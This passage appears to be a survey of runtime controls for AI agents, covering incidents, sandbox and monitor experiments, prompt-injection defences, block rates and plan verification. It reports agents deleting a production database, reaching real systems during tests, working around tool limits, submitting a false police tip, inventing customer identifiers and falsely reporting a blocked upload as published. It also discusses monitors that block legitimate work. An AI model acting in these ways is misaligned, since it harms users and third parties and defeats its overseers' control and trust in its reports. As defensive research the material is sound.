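The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

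When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it after the deletion and it may not describe what led to the action.

The rules were only text in a prompt, so they couldn't stop the call. Even if software had enforced the rule about Git commands, that rule wouldn't have covered storage volumes. The token's permissions were the only real limit on what the agent could do at Railway. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

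Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have avoided this. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's had access to the whole account, but admits that Railway's website didn't make the choice clear. Crane also writes that Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them too. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps copies elsewhere, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming this on April 27.

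A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever commands the model issued. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, such as in one project or environment, not which operations it can perform. If the job involved production domains, such a token might still have been able to delete the production volume. Limiting tokens by operation would solve this, but someone would have to predict which permissions each job needs, and a wrong guess would interrupt the work.

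Railway now keeps volumes recoverable for 48 hours after a program requests their deletion, as it already did for deletions made through its website. Previously, requests from programs took effect immediately. The delay resembles the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues, which hold an action back while the program continues. It should rarely interfere with an agent's work, because the next step seldom depends on the old data being gone, but it doesn't suit a company that has to erase data at once.

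Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that the agent can't give itself. That would have stopped the deletion, but it would also make automated scripts wait for a person whenever they clean up a test volume.

### Actions that no monitor checked

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the prompt described a simulated environment with no internet access.

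Someone had misconfigured the environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Starting in April, the models accessed systems belonging to three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the access. The prompt gave the models false information about their surroundings, so they may have treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

A firewall that blocked all traffic leaving the test environment would have prevented this, if someone had tested it before each run. For a self-contained exercise, this takes little work, since engineers only need to supply copies of any software the agent might download. Other tests need the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access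 on purpose, so a complete block would have made the test impossible. A list of permitted sites would have allowed part of the test, but the institute couldn't have observed how the model behaved on the open web.

A monitor can also be in the wrong place. Millstone and colleagues had a second language model review everything the agent wrote and replace unsafe messages. With this reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had at least one failure in 58.6 percent of trials, compared with none when the monitor sat between the agent and its tools. By the time the reviewer read a message, the agent had already received the data or made the change. The reviewer also required 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced useful answers.

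Sometimes a restriction covers one route to a resource and leaves others open. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude got around limits in its web-fetching tool, or reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic calls most of the behavior in this report "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. An author who limits one tool therefore has to expect the agent to try others, even when no attacker is involved.

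### Rules that the agent obeyed while causing harm

The same report describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

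On July 18, the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide with a police tip form. It filled in the form and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip in October, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic writes that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact.

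The instructions prohibited the harmful actions their writer could think of and allowed everything else, which is the weakness of default allow. A false tip is arguably "destructive", but software can't test for that without a more exact definition.

An enforceable rule could block all form submissions except on approved sites, but it would greatly limit this test because so much of the web depends on forms, including ordinary search boxes. The test could use copies of web pages instead, but these don't respond in all the ways real sites do. Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

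Adding "do not submit forms" to the prompt wouldn't have been enough. Fortune mentions another incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

Rules about where data may go have a similar weakness. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, gave a coding agent small tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attacks, text in the agent's files or tool results told it to send out a secret or change a protected file. The researchers used an open-weight model and compared five set-ups:

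- **No controls.** The agent could use the network and change files.
- **Guard.** A program checked each proposed call, including the destination of any upload, but not what the upload contained.
- **Sandbox.** The agent ran in an environment with no network access and couldn't change protected files.
- **Guard, sandbox and mediator.** The mediator, a program outside the sandbox, sent the uploads that the guard approved.
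- **The same with a content check.** The mediator also refused any upload containing a complete line from a file of secrets.

They ran every task twice in each set-up, first with a small set of tasks and then with a larger one:

| Set-up | Harmful runs, small set (of 14) | Harmless tasks completed, small set (of 8) | Harmful runs, larger set (of 36) | Harmless tasks completed, larger set (of 24) |
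|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| The same with a content check | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox prevented every harm the researchers could detect, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator restored the uploads but also delivered secrets, because the destination rule, working as written, allowed them to go to the approved service. The guard and the sandbox complemented each other in one respect. In the larger set, the guard alone missed two changes to protected files, while no such changes occurred in the set-ups with a sandbox.

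The content check stopped all but two of the leaks. Both were repeats of one task, in which the upload contained the secret but not the complete line. In a separate experiment with 80 runs, Singh and Srinivasa used a more elaborate guard that combined a security scanner with a language model as judge. When they added the mediator, it again delivered secrets in both runs of one attack, and the scanner never passed these uploads to the judge. The researchers couldn't score twelve other runs because the judge didn't produce a readable verdict.

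They then tried an exact list of permitted messages. This blocked both attacks. It also blocked both honest uploads, because the agent had written a line break differently from the list. After each refusal, the agent reported that it had published the message. When the researchers changed the rule to accept other ways of writing line breaks, both honest uploads went through and both attacks still failed. This kind of rule works for a fixed status message, but it can't permit a report whose wording nobody knows in advance.

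These experiments used one agent model and ran each task only twice in each set-up, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often they would happen in practice. The harm was also hard to measure. In another 72 runs, the researchers' detector missed three leaks that they later found by decoding the uploads. The same kind of decoding found no extra leaks in the runs in the table.

Millstone and colleagues' monitor controls content by removing protected values before the agent can read them. Even so, in 4 of the 1,065 trials with the full monitor, the agent's final answer contained a protected email address. The address had never entered the agent's context, but the agent had worked it out from other information that the policy allowed it to read. In another trial, the agent learned about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches.

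The invariant "no protected value enters the agent's context" held in all five trials. The company presumably wanted a stronger guarantee that nobody could learn the values from the agent. The leak through record counts breaks the kind of secrecy rule that Pandey and colleagues studied, because different hidden values would have produced different counts. The reconstructed addresses don't break even that rule, because the agent guessed them correctly and would have written the same addresses if the real ones had been different.

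Software could compare each answer with the protected addresses and block any match, but a refusal would confirm a correct guess. To prevent such guesses, the company would have to hide the information they are based on, which the agent may need for its work. For the record counts, Millstone and colleagues suggest giving less precise numbers, requiring a minimum number of matches or limiting the number of searches, but they tested none of these. Banning all searches on hidden fields would be simpler, but it would disable legitimate rules that use those fields to decide which records an agent may see.

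## When were the rules too strict to allow useful work?

Most of the evidence on overly strict rules comes from experiments that run the same tasks with and without restrictions, because few people file incident reports when an agent can't do a job. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment on coding agents.

### Coding agents on a locked-down machine

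The experiment used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which agents work through a shell on jobs such as compiling old software or setting up a web server. Davidovich and colleagues added Boundary-Bench, software that enforces restrictions through the operating system. They tested twelve models, each in a coding harness such as Codex or Claude Code, and ran every task three times at each of three levels:

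- At the open level, the agent has administrator rights, can write anywhere and can reach the whole internet.
- At the middle level, it runs as an ordinary user without administrator rights.
- At the strictest level, it also can't change system folders and can reach only 205 internet domains, mostly code hosts and sources of software packages. It can still write to its working folder, temporary folders and a few folders that its harness needs.

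Many companies impose similar restrictions on their employees' computers. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. A blocked action failed with an ordinary error, such as a message that the file system was read-only.

The table gives the results for five of the models on all 89 tasks:

| Model | Success, open level | Success, middle level | Success, strictest level | Change in cost, open to strictest |
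|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |

At the strictest level, all twelve models succeeded less often and cost more. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and costs rose by between 16 percent (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167 percent (Grok 4.5). Grok 4.5 kept its success rate high partly by spending far more on each task.

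Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. The twelve models' average success rate fell from 73.7 to 61.4 percent at the middle level, which removed those rights, and to 59.4 percent when limits on files and the network were added. Coding agents often need to install software, and the usual commands for that require administrator rights.

### Impossible tasks and harder ones

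Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level because they require something the rules forbid. Two require installing a program in a protected system folder, two require installing Python packages for the whole system, and two require putting configuration files or logs in other protected folders. The last requires counting the tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that isn't on the list of permitted domains.

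Agents still passed the Hugging Face task 13 times at the strictest level, because the grading program checks only whether the answer file contains the right number. In the trial that Davidovich and colleagues describe in detail, the agent never obtained the dataset, so the model may have memorized the answer. A company that looked only at the pass rate wouldn't have noticed that its rules had made the work impossible.

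For the other 82 tasks, the researchers confirmed that a solution within the rules exists. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the remaining 32. The agents' runs on these 82 tasks ended as follows:

| Outcome | Open level | Middle level | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
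| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped unusually early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents hardly ever gave up. When the usual method failed, they tended to build the missing software from source code or look for the data elsewhere, which took time. Davidovich and colleagues ran two of the tasks 100 times at the open level and 100 times at the strictest with GPT-5.6 Luna. Success fell from 90 to 29 percent on a task that involves training an image classifier, but stayed at 84 percent on one that involves compiling a program called CompCert. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both, so a rule can make a task more expensive even when it doesn't lower the success rate.

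Some apparent failures were grading errors. One task asks the agent to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. Agents without administrator rights did this in their working folder, but the grading program checked only the location an administrator would have used. When the researchers corrected the check, success on this task at the strictest level rose from 0 to 80.6 percent. The losses of 7.1 to 18.3 points across all 89 tasks are slightly too high because, unlike the table for the 82 tasks, they don't use the corrected checks.

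Checking whether each task's original solution still worked under the rules would have identified the harder tasks before any agent ran. On the 50 tasks where it still worked, the success rate fell from 73.8 to 71.8 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. Without the rules, the two groups were about equally difficult. The average cost rose to 2.6 times its original level on the 32 tasks and 1.14 times on the 50.

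A company could test a policy by collecting working solutions to typical jobs, replaying them under the proposed rules and looking at the ones that fail. This doesn't require running a model, and each failure identifies a specific rule to reconsider. The method covers only jobs that somebody has already solved, so it suits recurring work better than new requests.

### What the restrictions bought

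Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered useful work but not how much security they provided, so a company can't use their results to judge whether the restrictions were worthwhile. The strictest level would prevent an agent from altering system files or sending data to an unlisted server, but it would not enforce the inventory rule. The agent can read any file that its user account can read, and GitHub is a permitted domain, so the agent could upload the inventory there without being blocked.

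The amount of useful work lost is also hard to generalize because it depends on the list of allowed domains. The researchers adapted the list from the default for the web version of Claude Code and deliberately didn't fit it to the tasks. It omitted 21 of the 30 domains that the benchmark's own solutions use. A company that knew its agent's work in advance would have added some of them and lost less useful work. But nobody knows which sites an open-ended agent's next task will need, so an unfitted list is the more realistic test.

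All the evidence comes from one benchmark, with three runs per task at each level, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Accomplish AI, which employs the researchers, paid for the study.

### How SELinux became usable

Linux developers had a similar experience two decades earlier. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is a part of the Linux kernel that limits what each program may do. Ordinary Linux permissions let a program do whatever its user may do, so a program run by an administrator can do nearly everything. SELinux can restrict even those programs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) released it in December 2000, and developers added it to the main version of Linux three years later.

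Fedora Core 2, a free Linux system released in May 2004, came with a strict SELinux policy covering the whole machine. Morris (2008), in *Have You Driven an SELinux Lately?*, recalls that many applications failed unexpectedly. In some cases SELinux had exposed real programming errors, but developers generally agreed that the policy was too strict. Edge (2008), in *OLS*, reports from a talk by Morris that Fedora switched SELinux off by default for this reason.

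Daniel Walsh worked on SELinux at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora. In September 2004, he wrote in *What is SELinux targeted policy?* that the developers had found hundreds of problems in the policy, and that it conflicted with systems that users had customized in unexpected ways. According to the Fedora Project's *What is SELinux?*, anyone with more than a default installation would have needed local expertise to manage a single strict policy.

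The developers responded with a "targeted" policy, which Fedora Core 3 introduced in November 2004. It confined a few background services, such as the web server and the program that looks up internet addresses, and left almost everything else under ordinary Linux permissions. If the policy stopped the web server from working as an administrator wanted, the administrator could turn off protection for that service alone. This policy interfered so much less that Fedora could turn SELinux on by default.

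Coverage then grew gradually, and by April 2008 several hundred applications had policies. Developers had also noticed that administrators tended to customize programs in the same few ways, so they added simple switches for these changes, such as one that lets a file-transfer server open users' home folders. In an interview with Roberts about Fedora 8, Walsh explained that the strict and targeted policies had been merged, so an administrator could confine some users and leave others unrestricted.

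Morris's *SELinux smolt stats* reported in February 2008 that SELinux was enabled on 94 percent of the Fedora 8 systems that sent in data. He cautioned that it wasn't clear what the numbers meant, and an enabled system may record violations without blocking them. Sistla and colleagues estimate that practical SELinux policies took about five years to develop.

The targeted policy worked because it covered programs with narrow jobs. A web server reads certain folders and answers requests on certain network ports, and its developers know which ones. Users' own programs stayed unconfined because nobody could predict what they would need, and an open-ended agent resembles those programs more than it resembles a web server. A company can still copy the approach by writing strict rules for the predictable parts of an agent's work, such as paying refunds or deleting backups. Ordinary permissions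 are then the only safeguard for the rest of its work.

### Why most blocks fall on legitimate work

If harmful runs are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor will block more legitimate runs than harmful ones. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this about Tether, their monitor for shell commands. In their main test, Tether blocked every harmful run and 4.7 percent of benign runs.

Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful. Among 1,000 runs, the monitor blocks the harmful one and 4.7 percent of the other 999, which is about 47. So 47 of every 48 blocks fall on legitimate work. In general, the share of blocks that are mistakes is

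f(1 − h) / (f(1 − h) + dh)

where f is the false positive rate, h is the share of runs that are harmful, and d is the share of harmful runs that the monitor blocks. The table assumes that it blocks them all, so d = 1.

| False positive rate | 1 run in 100 is harmful | 1 run in 1,000 is harmful | 1 run in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 82% of blocks are mistakes | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
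| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

For at least half of a monitor's blocks to be correct, its false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of runs that are harmful. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor can wrongly block only about one legitimate run in 10,000. No monitor for open-ended agents that researchers have tested so far comes close to that rate.

Benchmarks can hide how often a monitor blocks useful work because they contain so many attacks. In the test of Tether, 344 of the 1,934 runs were harmful, so only 74 of the 418 blocked runs, or 18 percent, were benign. A company that used the same monitor with the same accuracy but faced far fewer attacks could find that nearly all its blocks were mistakes.

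The result also depends on which refusals count as mistakes. Counting only the 17 caused by Tether's imprecise tracking gives a false positive rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 is harmful, about 11 of every 12 blocks are mistakes.

A monitor that is usually wrong when it blocks may still be worth having. In the example with 47 mistaken blocks for each correct one, the monitor is worth using if one harmful run would do more damage than the 47 interruptions. This is easily true if the harm is the deletion of a live customer database and the interruptions are short delays, but probably false if the harm is a badly named file.

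### When a task changes along the way

A false positive rate from one set of tasks may not hold for another. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks make defences against prompt injection look less obstructive than they are. In AgentDojo, for example, an agent can plan most tasks completely from the user's request, and only 6 of the 97 tasks require a new plan along the way.

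The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require the agent to adjust its plan. In each task, the agent also has to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text. For instance, a bank may refuse a payment over $500 until the agent enters a code the bank has emailed. The user never mentioned email, and the bank's message is an instruction from a third party, just like a prompt injection.

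Li and colleagues tested ten defences, most of them with several models. The table shows the range of results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The task completion figures come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| Tool Filter | selects the permitted tools at the start | 2–8% | 0–4% |
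| CaMeL | runs a program written before the agent reads any data | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | updates its rules on tool calls during the run | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | plans at the start but can approve changes | 30–37% | 1–3% |
| ProtectAI | scans outside text for injected instructions | 0–2% | 0–1% |

Tool Filter would typically have removed the email tool before the bank asked for its code. CaMeL's program can't include a step that nobody foresaw. Progent can revise its rules, but with an average of 33 tools per task, it often got the permissions wrong. Over a long run, these errors added up until it had blocked nearly every useful tool. ProtectAI couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. The low attack rates in the table are partly due to how little these defences let the agent do.

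Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had the best balance of usefulness and security. It completed 55 percent of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 9 percent of cases. Training obstructs useful work less than strict rules do because the model's response to each instruction can depend on context, but it doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail.

CaMeL's result may be partly due to the work needed to set it up. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because the system needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues instructed the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because many runs otherwise stopped at that point. Some blocked tasks might have continued if a user had been present.

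The attacks were also weak against newer models. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72 percent of the tasks, and the standard attack succeeded against it only 0.9 percent of the time. With Tool Filter or CaMeL, it completed none of the tasks. A company using either defence would have lost all of the model's useful work to stop attacks that almost never succeeded, although a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

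*ActGov* (2026) found that rules written for one kind of work can block most tasks of another kind. The agent completed 77 percent of a set of AgentDyn tasks without a defence, 60 percent with a policy developed on similar tasks, and 10 percent with a policy developed on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded with the AgentDojo policy, because it blocked nearly everything unfamiliar.

### Why a finer rule can be both safer and less obstructive

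Making a single crude rule stricter increases safety but allows less useful work. A rule that uses more information can improve both safety and usefulness.

A monitor has to give the same verdict on any two situations it can't distinguish. In the inventory case, a rule that checks only the upload command will therefore either block an acceptable upload or allow an unacceptable one, however it is written. A rule that also checks the file's label can avoid both errors.

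Suppose an agent runs this command 1,000 times and the report contains confidential data in 10 of them:

| Rule | Leaks | Honest uploads blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the command | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse the command | 0 | 990 |
| Refuse if the file has a confidential label, with 50 honest files labelled too cautiously | 0 | 50 |

The labels don't have to be perfect to help. In this example they are wrong about 50 files, and the rule still prevents every leak while blocking about a twentieth as many honest uploads as a ban would. Extra information helped the cleaning robot's shield in the same way, since the probabilities let it allow trips that were very unlikely to fail.

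Experiments with agents support the same conclusion. On Toolathlon, Sapien, whose rules can refer to earlier results, ruled out more attacks and interfered with fewer tasks than a tool allowlist did. *Environment Steering* reports that data-flow rules let an agent complete 61 percent of AgentDyn tasks with no successful attacks. The nine existing defences it compared either let the agent complete few tasks or let many attacks through. However, its policies were checked by hand, which gave them an advantage over fully automatic systems.

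For each task, *ATrust* (2026) adjusts which outside sources the agent may rely on. Under attack on AgentDyn, its agents completed 5 to 38 percentage points more of the tasks than undefended agents, depending on the model. A defence can raise the completion rate because an agent that follows an injected instruction may never finish the user's task.

Finer-grained rules require someone to supply extra information, and a complicated policy is easier to get wrong than a ban.

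The restrictions in Boundary-Bench could be improved a lot in this way. They allow or block a connection based only on its destination, so the agent can't download a public file from Hugging Face but can upload a confidential one to GitHub. If the rules also took into account what the agent had read, they could allow the download until the agent had read confidential data, and block the upload. This would make one of the seven impossible tasks possible and keep the inventory on the machine. Similarly, a rule could let the agent add new programs to a system folder but not replace existing ones. It would also have to forbid new programs that share a name with an existing command, since the computer might run the new program instead.

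## What should happen after an action is blocked?

When most of a monitor's blocks fall on legitimate work, the response to a block can determine whether a mistake delays the agent by a few seconds or makes it fail the whole task. The table compares five responses, using the airline rule that the agent must check for flown flights before it cancels a reservation. In each case, the agent has just tried to cancel without checking.

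| Response | In the airline example | Main cost | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The run ends before the cancellation. | The customer's other requests go unanswered. | It holds, and the agent gets no second attempt. |
| Refuse and explain | The agent learns that it has to make the check first. | The agent may not find a permitted route. | It holds if the monitor also checks the next call. |
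| Substitute a safe action | The monitor makes the check instead. | The substitute may not be what the user wanted. | It holds if the substitute obeys the same rules. |
| Ask a person | An employee allows or refuses the cancellation. | The work waits, and the employee has to pay attention. | It shrinks to "no cancellation without a check or an approval". |
| Steer the agent | A plan made in advance shows the check as the next step. | Someone has to formalize the rules, and a model has to write the plan. | It holds if the monitor keeps checking, and the plan can also include required follow-ups. |

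### Stopping or refusing

In Schneider's theory, halting a program and refusing one step are equally powerful, so stopping the run adds nothing when the rules are exact. Stopping can also leave a job half done, for example when the agent has cancelled one flight but hasn't yet booked its replacement.

Stopping the agent after a blocked action is more useful when the monitor makes mistakes, because an agent that is allowed to continue can try again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model that approves commands in auto mode missed 17 percent of dangerous actions in one test. If misses were independent, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would get at least one through about 43 percent of the time.

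Ending a run at the first block would be too strict, however. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary tool calls. At that rate, a wrongful block would end about 55 percent of 200-call runs, again assuming independence.

Companies therefore let the agent continue after a block, but only up to a limit. Claude Code hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is there to ask. Codex interrupts its current turn after three refused actions in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

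### Explaining the refusal or correcting the call

When an operating system blocks an action, it usually returns only an error code. Zheng and colleagues argue that this confuses agents, so ActPlane, their kernel-level monitor, tells the agent which rule it broke and what to do next, such as running the tests before a commit. ActPlane resolved between 2.0 and 3.2 times as many violations as each of four other guards, one of which also checked actions in the kernel but gave no feedback.

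*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) measured how explaining a blocked call affects customer-service agents, using five small and medium-sized Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. Some agents were told only that the call had not run, while others were also told which rule it broke and given a hint.

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
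| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without a monitor, the agents completed 72.7 percent of the tasks. The explanations clearly reduced repeated attempts, but the rise in completed tasks may be due to chance. Recovery rates can't be very high in such a test, because some refused actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, should never happen.

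Explaining to the agent why an action was blocked doesn't weaken an exact rule, because the monitor checks the next call the same way. But the explanation can reveal information if the verdict depends on data the agent isn't allowed to read.

The monitor can also correct a blocked call, as a shield replaces a robot's unsafe move. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that changes a blocked call's arguments and proves that the policy permits the new version. For instance, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40.

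Wrong argument values caused 252 of the refusals, and the search found a permitted correction for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Sixty-four of those corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that such a refund is allowed, but the customer may have wanted the money elsewhere and might prefer to be asked, so someone has to define which changes preserve the user's intent. The search ran on recorded refusals, and no agent has yet received one of these corrections.

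### Agents that can't find another way

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that have to revise rejected actions over long conversations. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks. In some set-ups, the same model also checked each proposed action and explained its objections. The agent had three attempts per turn, and its last proposal ran even if the checker rejected it, so the checker couldn't guarantee that a rejected action stayed blocked.

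With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the checker intercepted 94 percent of forbidden proposals. Yet no set-up completed more than 5.3 percent of its tasks without a violation. Sah and colleagues report that recovery rates after a block ranged from almost zero to 21 percent. Planning and checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the title.

The blocks were probably not the main reason for the failures. Agents without a checker did no better, completing at most 2.6 percent of tasks without a violation. Runs with a rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for runs with neither. The agents' use of invented data was a bigger problem. When one customer declined to give identifying details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345 and got into an account. A checker that only reads text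 has trouble detecting this, but software could compare each identifier with what the customer and tools had supplied.

Allowing more turns didn't help much either. In a separate test on retail tasks, success rose from 3.2 percent with 15 turns to 5.2 percent with 30, and stayed there with up to 80. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* noted in August 2026 that nobody had independently replicated the study, and stronger models may recover much better.

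Blocks can also make an agent safe by leaving it unable to continue. He et al. tested several guards on 43 Toolathlon tasks, and the table shows their results for GPT-5.4-mini. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions while the agent runs.

| Guard | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a violation |
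|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 86.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| AgentSpec | 93.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 86.0% | 11.6% | 2.3% |

AgentSpec, the trigger-and-response language, more than doubled conformance, but the number of completed tasks fell from five to one. A company that looked only at conformance would have chosen the guard under which the agent completed the fewest tasks. The difference is only four tasks, so chance may explain part of it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent completed slightly more tasks under AgentSpec than without a guard.

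### Verifying a plan before any tool runs

Soteria (He et al.) is designed to give a blocked agent a permitted route to follow. Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes a plan, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules.

Some of these rules are tool contracts, which state what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. A payment tool's contract, for example, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the call returns a confirmation number. The other rules are formulas over the whole trace, like the airline formula.

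A plan is a graph of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent may take it. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking and only if no flight has been flown. In He and colleagues' example, the model writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
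2. Calculate the number of hours since the booking.
3. If the number is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, end without cancelling.
4. Cancel the reservation and end.

The verifier examines three things:

- **Contracts.** At every call, the facts established so far and the guard must together imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** Every step must be reachable, and the agent must always have a way forward. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover all cases. If the second were "more than 25", the plan would get stuck on a booking made 24.5 hours ago.
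- **Policy.** The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path through the plan and tests every formula wherever a path ends.

The plan passes the progress check but fails the policy check because of its first path:

| Path | Calls in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booked within 24 hours | look up, calculate hours, cancel | fails, because nothing checked for flown flights |
| Booked earlier | look up, calculate hours | passes, because the agent cancels nothing |

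Before the agent touches the reservation, Soteria sends the broken rule back to the model, which revises the plan. The new plan has to add the call that checks for flown flights and end without cancelling if the answer is "false", because the formula allows a cancellation only if the answer is "true".

Complicated plans are harder to verify, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. The model can use a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier needs to consider only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it couldn't.

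### Why Soteria still needs a monitor

Part of a plan may still be unverified after the last retry, and the agent may depart from even a perfect plan. Soteria's monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the trace and tests the formulas before the tool runs. If the agent tries to cancel without the required check, the monitor blocks the cancellation and reports which call is missing.

The agent also receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. For example, once the calculation shows that a booking is 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. The agent may make calls outside the plan, such as looking up a second reservation the customer mentioned, if they obey the rules. A strict mode forbids all calls outside the plan, which suits high-stakes procedures but also blocks harmless lookups.

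He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. For unguarded agents, the table lists the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without breaking a rule. With Soteria, the two shares are always equal.

| Model | Airline (50 tasks), no guard | Airline, Soteria | Retail (114 tasks), no guard | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon (43 tasks), no guard | Toolathlon, Soteria |
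|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 / 34.0% | 60.0% | 27.2 / 20.2% | 35.1% | 11.6 / 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 / 28.0% | 62.0% | 37.7 / 34.2% | 45.6% | 14.0 / 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 / 30.0% | 70.0% | 38.6 / 31.6% | 56.1% | 16.3 / 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 / 52.0% | 88.0% | 53.5 / 46.5% | 90.4% | 30.2 / 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, while the other guards reached at most 93 percent conformance in any test. Agents also completed more tasks without a violation with Soteria than with any other guard, for every model and benchmark.

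The plan helped even when there was nothing to block. On retail tasks that required a change, unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected change only 57 percent of the time. In one case, it gathered everything it needed for an exchange but then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that specified when to act, it completed the exchange.

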